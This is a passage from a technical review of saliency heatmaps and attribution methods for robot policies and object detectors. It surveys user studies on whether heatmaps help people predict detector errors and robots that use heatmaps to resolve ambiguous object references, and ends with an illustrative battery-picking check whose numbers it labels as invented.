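Kim and Park applied the method to OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that plans eight actions at a time, on 30 LIBERO tasks. In 25 of them, the input with the most credit changed at least once from one phase to the next. In tasks that differed in scene layout, the wrist camera mattered most early on, and the robot's state became more important later. In tasks that shared a scene and differed only in the goal, the instruction mattered most early on. *Let It Be Simple* supports this last result with a different policy. Without the instruction, its success rate fell from 96.8% to 8.8% on the tasks with different goals, but only from 99.6% to 97.2% on those with different objects.

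The figure of 25 tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. If the leading input in each of five phases were picked at random, it would change at least once in 99.6% of tasks. The credits are also noisy. In artificial examples with known answers, the average error was below 0.03 with the 128 random orders used here. That could still be large relative to the credits, because 20 credits that add up to at most 1 have an average of at most 0.05. Kim and Park also count ties as joint leads, and in 55 of the 92 changes they found, at least one input led both before and after the change.

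The deletion and insertion tests provide better evidence. The deletion test replaced the top one to five pairs and measured how much success the robot lost. The insertion test kept only those pairs and measured how much success the robot regained. Each score is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better on both tests, unlike in the deletion tests for detectors.

| Ranking | Success lost (deletion) | Success regained (insertion) |
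|---|---|---|
| Shapley credit over the whole run | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley credit within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Drop in success when one pair is replaced | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The whole-run ranking clearly beat the one based on immediate changes in the action. But on deletion, it had no clear advantage over replacing one pair at a time, so measuring task success probably matters more here than dividing credit in an elaborate way. The simpler method did much worse on insertion, as the second toy task suggests it would, because it gives no credit to inputs that can replace each other. All the insertion scores are low because the robot rarely succeeds with only five of about 20 pairs intact.

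Kim and Park rechecked the strongest interactions with new sets of the other pairs. Initially positive interactions averaged +0.182 in the recheck, while initially negative ones averaged only −0.066 and changed sign more often. They report that among pairs with negative interactions, the later input contributed 3.3 times as much when the earlier one was missing. Some increase follows from the definition, since a negative interaction means that the later input contributes more without the earlier one.

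### Success without returning to the usual path

After replacing an early input, Kim and Park also measured whether a later input brought the gripper back towards its original path and whether it helped the task succeed. In 62.5% of cases with negative interactions, the later input compensated for the loss without bringing the gripper back towards that path. The gripper's average distance from the original path in this group grew from 2.4 cm to 10.5 cm. Among control pairs with almost no interaction, the gripper moved back towards its path in half of the cases, but the later input compensated for the loss in only 18.8%.

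An arm that has left its usual path is therefore not necessarily failing. But some of these cases may only be delays, because the comparison uses the gripper's position at the same time step. A robot that follows the original path exactly, but one second late, would count as having left it.

### What the method cannot explain

The method can show that the wrist camera mattered during the grasp, but not whether the policy used the part, the gripper's fingers or a sticker. It also explains only success. If the robot always fails with all its inputs intact, there is no success to divide, and the credits add up to zero or less. Each task's phases come from one successful run, and all reruns start from the same position, so the results may not apply to other layouts.

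The phase boundaries also stay fixed in time. If losing the wrist camera delays the grasp by 20 steps, the robot may still be grasping during the steps labeled as transport. The credit for transport would then partly reflect the grasp.

The choice of replacement also affects the results. An average robot state gives the policy a position for the arm that is probably wrong, so it isn't equivalent to a missing state. Kim and Park repeated the analysis with grey, blurred and noisy replacements and found rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 between the results, so they recommend relying more on the order of the pairs than on the exact credits. The order may also differ for another policy. Lu and colleagues' policies did better without robot state, whereas the one in *Let It Be Simple* nearly always failed on long tasks without it.

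A task with 20 pairs needs 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs for one kind of replacement. Testing every combination would take over a million runs. At 30 seconds per run, the limit Cowling set on the real arm, 2,688 runs would take more than 22 hours, not counting time to reset the scene. All 30 tasks together need about 78,000 runs, which is practical only in simulation.

### Reading one heatmap on a real robot

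An operator can treat a hot region as something that may affect the next movement, but shouldn't stop the robot for that reason alone. A cold region doesn't prove that the movement is safe, since small errors can build up. Maps from just before a grasp, a release or a change of direction probably deserve the most attention, because mistakes at those moments are harder to correct.

An engineer who suspects that the robot depends on a sticker can test this without attribution scores by comparing success rates with the sticker covered and uncovered. The comparison needs many runs, since even a difference between 18 successes out of 20 and 12 out of 20 could be due to chance. Covering the sticker only during the grasp would show whether it matters at that stage.

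## Do heatmaps help people predict a detector's mistakes?

The user studies of D-RISE and the DExT toolkit measured only how plausible heatmaps looked. An operator deciding when to check the robot's work would find heatmaps more useful if they helped people anticipate the detector's errors. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, tested whether they do by training people on a detector's output with or without heatmaps. Training improved some of their predictions, but the heatmaps added no measurable benefit.

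### Two prediction tasks on driving scenes

The detector was YOLOv5s, a small, fast version of YOLO, and the images came from CODA, a dataset of unusual road scenes. Qi and colleagues recruited 68 people aged 18 to 30 at a university. Each person worked through three sets of 32 images, one before training, one during it and one after. The researchers picked images so that the detector's misses and false alarms were about equally common and together roughly matched the number of hits.

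Before and after training, participants did two tasks. In one, they predicted what the detector would find in a new image. Boxes marked the real vehicles, and participants clicked on those they expected the detector to find. They also clicked on anything else they expected it to mistake for a vehicle.

In the other task, they saw a vehicle the detector had found and a copy of the image with a block of coloured noise over part of that vehicle. They had to judge whether the noise would change the detector's output, which occlusion methods test by running the detector. The block was a quarter as wide and a fifth as tall as the vehicle's bounding box, so it covered 5% of the box.

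During training, everyone saw the detector's hits marked in green, its misses in blue and its false alarms in red. One group could also switch to heatmaps, which Qi and colleagues computed with FullGrad-CAM++. Neither group saw heatmaps during the prediction tasks.

| Measure | Change after training | Did heatmaps affect the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of false alarms predicted | Increased (p < 0.001) | No (p = 0.288) |
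| Share of real false alarms predicted | Increased (p < 0.001) | No (p = 0.845) |
| Telling hits from misses | No clear change (p = 0.244) | No (p = 0.533) |
| Judging the effect of covering part of a vehicle | Improved (p = 0.009) | No (p = 0.713) |

To measure how well people told hits from misses, Qi and colleagues used $d'$, a standard measure of discrimination:

$$d' = z(\text{share of hits clicked}) - z(\text{share of misses clicked})$$

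The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose someone clicks on 80% of the vehicles the detector found and 60% of those it missed. Then $d'$ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. If training makes this person more sceptical, the shares may fall to 70% and 47%, but $d'$ stays at about 0.6. The person now expects more misses but is no better at predicting which vehicles the detector will miss.

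The improvement on false alarms is less certain than it looks in the table. People were scored on the share of the detector's false alarms they clicked on, with no penalty for clicking on things the detector had correctly ignored. They clicked more after training, which would tend to raise the score even if they chose at random. There was also no untrained group for comparison, so practice may explain part of the improvement on both tasks.

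People's overall picture of the detector didn't become more accurate either. Before training, their predictions resembled their own performance at finding vehicles. Afterwards, the predictions resembled it less but were no closer to the detector's actual performance. A robot operator could similarly learn that the robot doesn't see as a person does without learning how often it fails.

### Did people already know where to look?

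Qi and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps were redundant because people already looked at the features the detector used. They tracked people's eyes during the prediction tasks, turned the gaze data into attention maps, and ran the deletion test on them, removing 1% of the image at a time. The attention maps scored about as well as the heatmaps, with no significant difference in either task. Across images, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.79 in the first task and 0.53 in the second. During training, people also looked at similar places whether or not they had heatmaps.

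The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because a deletion score depends on the detection as well as on the map. With almost any map, the detector may lose a faintly detected distant car after a few deletions but still detect a large nearby truck after many. Two maps that highlight different parts of the same vehicles could therefore have strongly correlated scores. Comparing the maps region by region would have tested the explanation more directly.

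If the explanation is right, the result also applies only to detectors that rely on the features people expect. Nobody would guess that a detector finds fire hydrants by a blue dot, or that a pose estimator uses the markers around a toy ape. Heatmaps have the most to add in such cases, but Qi and colleagues didn't plant any such hidden cue, so their result is little evidence of whether heatmaps help people notice one.

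Participants also saw no heatmaps during the prediction tasks, whereas an operator would normally see one for the detection in question. They had to generalize from 32 training images to new scenes. The experiment therefore shows that people didn't learn more about the detector from heatmaps in a short session. It didn't test whether seeing a heatmap for a doubtful detection would help someone reject it.

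The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Qi and colleagues planned for medium-sized effects. With two groups of 34 each, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in improvement only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations. For the covering task, the published statistics imply a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations, with a margin of error of nearly half a standard deviation. This makes a large benefit unlikely but not a moderate one. The participants were also young adults looking at road scenes, while a robot's operator may spend months working with the same few parts.

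Huawei funded the study and employed one of its authors. This is unlikely to explain the null result, since three of the four authors had helped develop FullGrad-CAM++ and had reason to hope it would work.

### Objects the detector overlooked

A heatmap explains a detector's output, but a missed object has no detection to explain, so Qi and colleagues expected heatmaps to be less useful for predicting misses. This gap is serious for robots because an undetected hand in a workspace can be more dangerous than a false alarm that stops the arm.

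D-RISE and the DExT toolkit can produce a map for a missed object only after someone has noticed the miss, so they give an operator no warning.

A map for a whole class covers the region of a missed object, but it may show no heat there. *FireRescue* (2025), which presents a modified YOLO detector for emergency scenes, includes Grad-CAM maps with almost no heat on fire trucks that the original detector missed. The paper takes this as the reason for the misses, but the low heat reveals little beyond the misses themselves, since smoke, an unusual angle or a lack of similar training images could all produce it.

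Heatmaps of objects the model found may be more useful for predicting which objects it will miss. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier whose map for a train highlights the rails. Someone who saw this map might expect the classifier to miss a train on a snow-covered track.

Their experiment offers some support for this idea. Sixty-four people with technical backgrounds predicted whether a classifier would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the classifier's results, and half the participants also saw heatmaps for those 12. As in the driving study, nobody saw a heatmap for the test image. People who saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others (p = 0.045), a gain of less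 than one photograph in 14.

The paper gives separate scores for hits, misses and false alarms, both for all participants and, in its conclusion, for errors predicted with heatmaps. Together these imply the following results:

| Classifier's result | Photographs | Correct predictions with heatmaps | Correct predictions without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 6 | 80% | 79% |
| Miss | 4 | 44% | 30% |
| False alarm | 4 | 49% | 45% |

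Most of the gain came from photographs in which the classifier missed the animal, even though the heatmaps for those photographs showed very little. People may have learned what the classifier needed to see from the heatmaps of animals it recognized. However, the result comes from four photographs, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about particular kinds of error. They didn't fully balance the order of the photographs, and they included none in which the classifier correctly reported no animal.

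Even with heatmaps, people predicted both kinds of error less accurately than they would have by tossing a coin. They expected the classifier to be right in about two-thirds of cases, but it was right in only 43%. Answering "yes, it will report the animal" every time would have scored 10 out of 14, or 71%, although participants couldn't have known this.

The heatmaps changed which features people thought were important to the classifier. Of the features listed by people who saw heatmaps, 84% were things a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline, compared with 55% in the group without heatmaps. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that heatmaps may therefore draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as contrast and lighting. Someone checking a robot's detector could study the heat on a part and miss that glare from a new lamp is causing the errors.

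### Benefits, null results and costs across 68 studies

Results are also mixed across many other experiments. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, mostly for image classifiers. Forty-seven of them compared people who had heatmaps with people who had none. Of those, 26 reported that heatmaps helped, 33 that they had no effect and 14 that they hurt performance. A study could report different effects in different conditions, so these counts overlap and don't show how large or typical a benefit is. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

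How much heatmaps helped varied more with the type of task than with the method used to make them. According to Müller, heatmaps help when the answer depends on where the model gets its evidence. They helped most consistently when people were looking for biases, such as a classifier's reliance on the background instead of the object. They also helped people learn which small features distinguished two similar kinds of leaf.

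Heatmaps were much less useful when the model used the right part of the image and still got the answer wrong. In experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022), which the review covers, heatmaps didn't help people predict when a classifier would confuse two similar species of fox. The maps looked almost the same for correct and incorrect labels. An operator would have the same problem with two battery components that differ only in a small printed code, because heat on the code doesn't show whether the detector read it correctly.

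The cause of the error also matters. According to the review, heatmaps led people to judge a classifier more realistically when it relied on a misleading background cue, but not when the training labels were wrong or the weights had been scrambled. In those cases, people tended to ignore the maps and rely on the labels. For a robot, heatmaps could therefore reveal a dependence on the tray, but probably not that somebody had mixed up two part names in the training data.

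Müller also found that heatmaps helped people judge the model mostly when it was wrong, but helped them classify images themselves only when it was right. An operator does both tasks, identifying the part in the tray while deciding whether to trust the robot's label. A heatmap could help the operator see more quickly what the robot saw, but for the same reason it could delay them in noticing that the robot was wrong.

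### Accepting wrong outputs

Several studies in the review found that heatmaps made people agree with a model more often without making their decisions more accurate. People tend to infer that the model is right when the heat lies on something informative. Maehigashi and colleagues (2023) found that well-placed, easily understood heatmaps led people to accept a model's output whether or not it was correct. Experts can make such errors too. Sayres and colleagues (2019) found that heatmaps led doctors to diagnose disease in images from healthy patients.

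This tendency can be hard to spot in an average score. Suppose a robot identifies 95 parts out of 100 correctly. Without heatmaps, an operator accepts 90 of the correct identifications and rejects 3 of the 5 wrong ones, making 93 good decisions. With heatmaps, the operator accepts 94 of the correct ones but rejects only 1 of the wrong ones, making 95 good decisions. The score improves, but the operator now accepts four wrong identifications instead of two. Experiments should therefore report separately how many correct and wrong outputs people accept.

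Heatmaps can lead people to agree with a model at the wrong times. Cau and colleagues (2023) found that heatmaps made people agree more often with a model's uncertain outputs and less often with its confident ones. A confidence score, which a detector already provides, would have been a better guide in that study.

Heatmaps computed without the model can also mislead people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people studied a classifier's output on 5 images and then predicted it for 7 new ones. People who saw heatmaps of this kind, which marked visually striking regions (the older sense of "saliency"), predicted worse than those who saw no maps.

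Other studies in Müller's review found that distorting heatmaps made little difference. The results are compatible, because a misleading map does harm only if people need it for their task. People can estimate someone's age from a photograph without using the heatmap, but they have little other evidence when trying to work out what a classifier relies on.

### User ratings, performance and mathematical scores disagree

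A developer who can't run tests with operators might choose a heatmap method by its ratings or its deletion and insertion scores. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) checked whether these measures lead to the same choice. They divided 166 graduates in information and communication technology into three groups and showed each group one kind of heatmap for an image classifier.

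In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one class with their heatmaps. They estimated what percentage of that class the classifier would label correctly, then predicted which of six more photographs it would get right. The table gives their average results and scores for the heatmaps.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
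| Wrong predictions for new photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Heat inside the object's box | 39% | 44% | 41% |

People estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM, but Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical measures, including deletion and heat inside the box. Satisfaction and trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, so researchers could not have used those ratings to identify the method that helped people most.

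Better scores on some mathematical measures went with worse performance. For LIME, people made worse estimates in rounds where the maps had better insertion scores. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for LIME and Guided Backpropagation, but there was no detectable relationship for Grad-CAM. Each group saw only 12 classes, and some may have been harder to judge, so these relationships could change with a different selection.

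Grad-CAM's lead was small and may partly reflect how the researchers displayed the maps. They laid the Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph, the LIME maps over a faint one, and the Guided Backpropagation maps over none. The original photograph appeared above every map, but people shown the LIME or Guided Backpropagation maps had to work harder to match the highlighted areas to the object.

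Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation might suit audits where faithfulness matters most, though they acknowledge that the evidence is inconclusive. Using it for this looks risky, because the method still outlined objects after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized a classifier's weights.

The study had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether any of the three methods helped. The error rates of 37% to 40% are lower than the 50% expected from guessing, but people might have done just as well without heatmaps, by judging how difficult each photograph looked.

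### Why results for classifiers may not apply to detectors

A classifier labels a whole photograph, so a heatmap adds a location. A detector already draws a box around the object, so its heatmap adds only which parts of the object or its surroundings affected the output. If heatmaps help mainly by showing where a model gets its evidence, as Müller's review suggests, they add less to a detector's output than to a classifier's.

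*ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) tested whether people could tell from a heatmap which person in a crowd the detector had found. They were right 94.0% of the time with ODAM, 60.7% with D-RISE and 14.2% with Grad-CAM, which highlights everybody. This is a useful check on how well the heatmaps locate the detected person, but on an operator's screen the bounding box already shows that, and people weren't asked to predict the detector's errors.

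Heatmaps may help people more with classifiers than with detectors, but this is still a hypothesis. Qi and colleagues contrast their null result for detectors with the benefit Alqaraawi and colleagues found for classifiers, but the two experiments also used different images, heatmap methods and participants. The classifier result was barely statistically significant. A fair comparison would give the same people both kinds of model on the same scenes. Müller's review can't settle this question because it excluded several studies of finding targets in images. In those studies, people with heatmaps also had the model's output while the comparison group had neither, so any benefit could have come from the output alone.

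*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) measured how people rate a detector, not whether they can predict its mistakes. Participants rated a simulated detector that marked people near railway tracks with red ellipses. The ellipses were made by hand, but participants were told that they showed where the AI had attended. Across three experiments, the ratings depended most on where people stood relative to the tracks, even though the instructions said the AI couldn't process this. Someone checking a detector in a robot workcell might likewise judge a missed person beside the arm more harshly than one by the far wall. That makes sense for deciding which errors to fix first, but it distorts an estimate of how often the detector fails.

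Stanescu and colleagues tested their augmented-reality heatmaps with 16 people who had experience with AI. The live heatmaps required more effort than heatmaps on pre-recorded images, and trust did not differ significantly between the two. The study had no condition without heatmaps, and its published measures cover opinions and workload, not how well people predicted errors.

In an earlier trial of the same system, six people inspected a detector's response to a television remote on a cluttered desk. One participant said the heatmaps immediately showed what else the detector might mistake for a remote. A follow-up could test this by asking people, with and without the heatmap, to name the objects most likely to cause false alarms, then comparing their answers with the detector's output as the camera moves.

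## People working with robots that show or use heatmaps

Very few experiments on heatmaps have involved a robot. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), the instructions introduced an image classifier as a robot called Sam, but participants only looked at photographs and agreed or disagreed with its labels. A handful of studies used setups closer to a workcell: a robot arm that asks questions, a simulated robot in virtual reality, and a household robot that takes spoken commands. None of them had an operator look at a heatmap of a proposed grasp and decide whether to allow it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this either.

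### Finding the object a person described

A robot can also use a heatmap itself, without showing it to anyone. Suppose someone asks for "the brown vegetable on the top right", and the robot's detector has never trained on turnips. The detector draws no box there, so the robot has no candidate to consider. Doğan, Melsión and Leite (2023), in *Leveraging explainability for understanding object descriptions in ambiguous 3D environments*, get the candidates from a heatmap instead:

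1. A captioning model, NeuralTalk2, computes how probable the person's description is as a caption for the camera image.
2. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of that probability's logarithm to make a heatmap of the areas that support the description.
3. The software counts the separate hot areas, ignoring any smaller than 150 pixels.
4. A standard clustering algorithm, K-means, groups the hot pixels by position and colour, which can separate areas that run into each other.
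5. The software draws a box around each group and ranks the boxes by heat.

The ranking step uses the heatmap's display colours rather than the underlying heat values, and weights a pixel's red by 0.7 and its green by 0.3. On the usual rainbow scale, the hottest areas are red and slightly cooler ones are yellow, which a screen makes from full red and full green. A yellow area would score 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 and a pure red one 0.7, so the method could rank the cooler area first.

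Doğan and colleagues compared the method with MAttNet, which first detects objects and then scores how well each one fits the description. They used 25 images with one target object each, and online workers wrote ten descriptions of every target as if talking to a robot. Easy images had a few common objects with one lookalike each. Medium images had at least three lookalikes per object, and hard ones also included unusual objects such as papayas and artichokes.

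| Images | Descriptions | Which method found the target more often? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 easy | 70 | MAttNet (p < 0.001) |
| 8 medium | 80 | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |
| 10 hard | 100 | Heatmap method (p = 0.009) |
| All 25 | 250 | No clear difference (p = 0.23) |

On the easy images, the target was always among MAttNet's first three boxes, while the heatmap method missed it for 22 of the 70 descriptions. On the hard images, the heatmap method did better than MAttNet, but the most common result for both was that none of the three boxes matched. The 100 hard descriptions come from only ten images, so the difference is probably less certain than the p-value suggests.

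The standard for a match was loose, too. A box counted if

$$\mathrm{IoU} - \frac{d^2}{c^2} > 0$$

where $d$ is the distance between the centres of the two boxes and $c$ is the diagonal of the smallest box that contains both. A square box of the right size passes even if it is off by three-quarters of its width, with an IoU of only 0.14. A gripper aimed at its centre would miss the object.

A flat image can also mislead the robot about distance. The mug that looks closest to some books may be far behind them. Doğan and Leite (2021), in *Using Depth for Improving Referring Expression Comprehension in Real-World Environments*, therefore compute a second heatmap from a depth image and keep only the areas that are hot in both. In 70 indoor scenes, this version found the target more often than the colour-only one (p = 0.001). The gain was clear in the 35 scenes whose descriptions depended on distance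 (p = 0.004) but not in the other 35 (p = 0.12). Because the method keeps only the overlap, it loses an object that either heatmap misses.

### Asking which banana

The earlier tests used stored images, but Iovino, Doğan and colleagues (2022) ran the colour-only method on a YuMi, a two-armed industrial robot, in *Interactive Disambiguation for Behavior Tree Execution*. A person teaches the robot to put a banana in a bowl by guiding its arm through the task three times. If there are two bananas when the robot later does the task by itself, it computes a heatmap for "banana" to find the candidate regions. It then works out which spatial relation best distinguishes each candidate and asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person means the one to the left of the bowl. A full round takes about 30 seconds.

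Four employees of ABB, the robot's manufacturer, tried the system for the first time. It worked for three, and object detection failed for the fourth. With so few people, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Pandemic restrictions prevented a larger study, but Iovino and colleagues describe an earlier user study by Doğan, Torre and Leite (2022), in which a robot that was unsure either asked a question of this kind or asked for a new description. It found the object more often and in fewer turns when it asked the questions.

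The banana trials don't show how much the heatmap contributed. The robot's detector recognised bananas and had already numbered both, which is how the robot noticed the ambiguity. When the detector knows the category, the system also replaces the heatmap's regions with the nearest detected objects. The robot could therefore have asked about both bananas without a heatmap. Trials with objects the detector doesn't know would be more informative, because the method's advantage was on images with such objects.

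The people in these trials answered questions and did not have to interpret a heatmap, so errors in the map were easy to correct. If the heat is on the wrong banana, the person says no and the robot suggests the other. In *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), participants had to correct a robot that had picked the wrong object, and all of them eventually succeeded by answering its questions. But a question helps only if the right object is among the candidates. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) presents a method for choosing questions that narrow the choice quickly and are easy to answer, and deliberately tests the questions separately from the detector's accuracy.

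A map can also help a robot decide whether to ask for clarification. *CLUE* (Abrini and Chetouani, 2026) uses the attention map of a vision-language model for this. With two apples on a table, the instruction "detect the apple" produces two peaks of attention, and adding the word "red" leaves one. A small network uses the map to classify the instruction as ambiguous or not. It was right 73.2% of the time on about 200 pairs of real images and instructions. Training the vision-language model to answer yes or no directly gave an accuracy between 63.2% and 82.6%, depending on the prompt, the number of layers and how much of the model was retrained. The best of these versions was more accurate than the network using the map, but the map also indicates which objects might be confused.

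### Glowing obstacles in virtual reality

In *Immersive Explainability*, De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) showed people what influenced a simulated robot as it drove to a goal past furniture and other obstacles. The robot used lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. It had no camera and did not pick anything up. Its policy used 15 distance readings and the goal's position to set the robot's forward and turning speeds.

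The researchers took the gradient of the forward speed with respect to each distance reading and ignored its sign. They rescaled the results from 0 to 1 and gave each object the highest value of any beam that hit it. The virtual-reality headset showed white outlines around the objects, with thicker outlines for higher values. It could also show the lidar beams, which turned from green to red where they hit something.

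Each of the 24 participants used four displays: outlines, beams, both or neither. They saw 12 scenes with each display. In each scene, the robot drove for three seconds and stopped, and the display stayed on for one more second. Participants then ranked five objects by their importance to the robot. After each set of 12 scenes, they answered eight questions on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Effect of the outlines | Effect of the lidar beams |
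|---|---|---|
| Ranking the objects | Better (p < 0.001) | No clear effect (p = 0.657) |
| Feeling able to perceive, understand and predict the robot | Higher (p = 0.030) | Higher (p = 0.046) |
| Trust | No clear effect (p = 0.216) | No clear effect (p = 0.202) |
| Plausibility of the display | No clear effect (p = 0.062) | Higher (p < 0.001) |

People ranked the objects only slightly better with outlines than without. De Heuvel and colleagues measured agreement with the correct order using Kendall's $\tau$. Without ties, $\tau$ is the number of pairs of objects in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs (ten for five objects). The average was 0.42 without outlines and 0.52 with them, or about 7.1 and 7.6 correct pairs out of ten. People did fairly well without outlines, probably because they guessed that objects close to the robot or in its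 path mattered most.

The correct order also came from the gradient values that set the thickness of the outlines. The test therefore shows that people could read some of the display and remember it briefly, but not that they understood the robot, because nobody removed an object to see whether the robot's speed changed. People answered a questionnaire about whether they felt able to predict the robot's behaviour, but they never had to predict its next movement.

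Two display choices could mislead an operator. The outlines show only what affects the robot's forward speed, so a box that makes the robot swerve without slowing down may get no outline. The rescaling hides how strongly each reading affects that speed. Gradients of 0, 1 and 2 produce the same outlines as gradients of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the most influential reading always gets a value of 1, even when nothing in the room affects the speed much.

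Asking people how satisfied they were with an explanation would not have been a good substitute for testing their predictions. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) found a correlation of 0.949 between people's trust in a robot and their satisfaction with its explanations. Scores that correlate this strongly may reflect one general impression of the robot, and they don't show whether people would notice its mistakes.

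### A screen that showed what the robot saw and heard

Engineers have long used displays of a robot's perception to find faults. In *Situated Language Understanding with Human-like and Visualization-Based Transparency* (2016), Perlmutter, Kernfeld and Cakmak tested whether such a display also helps ordinary users. Their system, LUCIT, interpreted pointing gestures and spoken commands, such as a request to put a cup on a shelf. The robot always repeated the command aloud, looked at the target and pointed to it. A screen or virtual-reality headset could also show, without a heatmap, the objects and surfaces the robot had found, its estimate of where the person was pointing, the words it had recognized and the command it had inferred.

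Twenty people gave the robot 15 commands under each of three conditions: no display, the screen and the headset. With the screen, their commands were significantly more accurate, took less time and used fewer words. Pointing contributed to about 10% of commands without a display, 30% with the screen and 50% with the headset. One participant learned from the display that the robot had misheard "dust" as "does". But when the researchers removed the displays for the last five commands, the improvements in accuracy and speed disappeared. The displays seem to have helped mainly while people could see them. The same might be true of the heatmaps that Qi and colleagues removed before testing people.

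Everyone had their first session without a display, so some of the display's apparent benefit could have come from practice. Perlmutter and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people improved by the same percentage from the first session to the second as from the second to the third. If practice helps most at the start, as it often does, the correction was too small.

The study was also not a close test of whether people can check a robot's grasp, because the researchers told the robot which objects were present and where each should be, so the display had no wrong labels for people to catch. The robot didn't carry out the commands. Participants did the actions themselves after each group of commands. Of the 20 participants, 11 preferred the screen, 8 preferred no display and 1 preferred the headset.

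### Recent systems with robot arms

In several robot systems from 2026, operators work without heatmaps. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), a robot copies tasks from videos of people. The operator can lock a detection so that its label doesn't jump to another object, make the robot forget all its detections of an object, and confirm whether a closed gripper is holding anything. These controls let the operator correct an error without knowing why it happened.

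*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) deals with cases where a wheelchair-mounted robot arm fails to offer a grasp. The user can ask the robot why it isn't offering to pick something up. In a pilot run by the experimenters, the objects included two toys missing from the robot's database. The robot offered to grasp a cup and a thermos bottle again once the problems blocking those grasps had been solved.

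People can also learn what to correct from verbal explanations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares three kinds of request in a study where people demonstrated corrections to a real arm. The requests either named the features the robot was unsure about, gave no context, or followed a demonstration of the robot's current behaviour.

Heatmaps of a whole movement can be too vague for an operator to use. *SIR* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a policy that closes a drawer. The highlighted area moved between the arm, the gripper and the drawer, and over the run it covered nearly the entire image. The researchers concluded that such maps did not work for interpreting the policy.

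### Checking a battery before the robot picks it

No experiment has tested this case, so the following scenario is based on reasoning and its numbers are invented. A robot proposes to pick a battery from a tray. The operator sees a box around the part, the label "battery" with a confidence of 0.94, and a heatmap that applies only to this detection.

Heat on the part in the box is only slightly reassuring, since the label may still be wrong. Suppose 95% of the robot's detections are correct, and the heat lies on the part in 90% of correct detections and 70% of wrong ones. Heat on the part then raises the probability that a detection is correct from 95% to 96%, while heat elsewhere lowers it to 86%. An operator who rejected every detection with heat elsewhere would therefore mostly be stopping the robot over correct detections.

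Suppose the heat is on a battery holder beside the battery. The operator should first check that the bounding box is around the battery and doesn't extend over the holder. If the box is right, the detector may have learned that batteries usually lie next to holders. The current pick could still be fine, but the detector may miss the battery once the robot removes the holder.

Heat on the background could mean the detector relies on the tray, for example on a printed outline marking where a battery belongs. The detector might then report a battery in an empty slot. The heat could also be noise or, for a transformer-based model, an effect like the hot corners in Agrawal and colleagues' maps. The operator can't tell which of these caused the heat by looking at the map.

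Covering the hot region in the real scene can help the operator check a heatmap. The operator stops the arm, runs the detector a few times to see how much the confidence varies, and then covers the holder with a card the same colour as the tray. As a control, the operator moves the card to a cold area of the same size, equally close to the battery.

| What the card covers | Confidence in "battery" |
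|---|---|
| Nothing, five runs | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| The holder (hot) | 0.41 |
| An empty part of the tray (cold) | 0.93 |

These results would show that the detector depends on the holder in this scene. That conclusion would hold even if the heatmap were unfaithful, because the operator used the map only to decide where to put the card, then measured the effect on the detector directly. The test also shows whether the box moves, which matters for the gripper.

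If the confidence stayed at 0.93 with the holder covered, the detector wouldn't need the holder here. The map could be wrong, or the battery alone could provide enough evidence. The operator can test whether the surroundings alone are also enough by taking the battery out of its slot. If the detector still reports a battery there, it is relying on something other than the battery, even if its heatmap looks sensible.

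The card can itself cause errors by casting a shadow or looking like another part, so the control is necessary. The check also takes far longer than looking at a map, so it is best suited to setting up a workcell and investigating the occasional doubtful pick.

Covering a battery's printed code can't confirm the label, though, since the detector may rely on the code and still misread it. A better test is to put a similar-looking part that isn't a battery in the same place. If the detector calls that a battery too, the operator knows not to trust the label.
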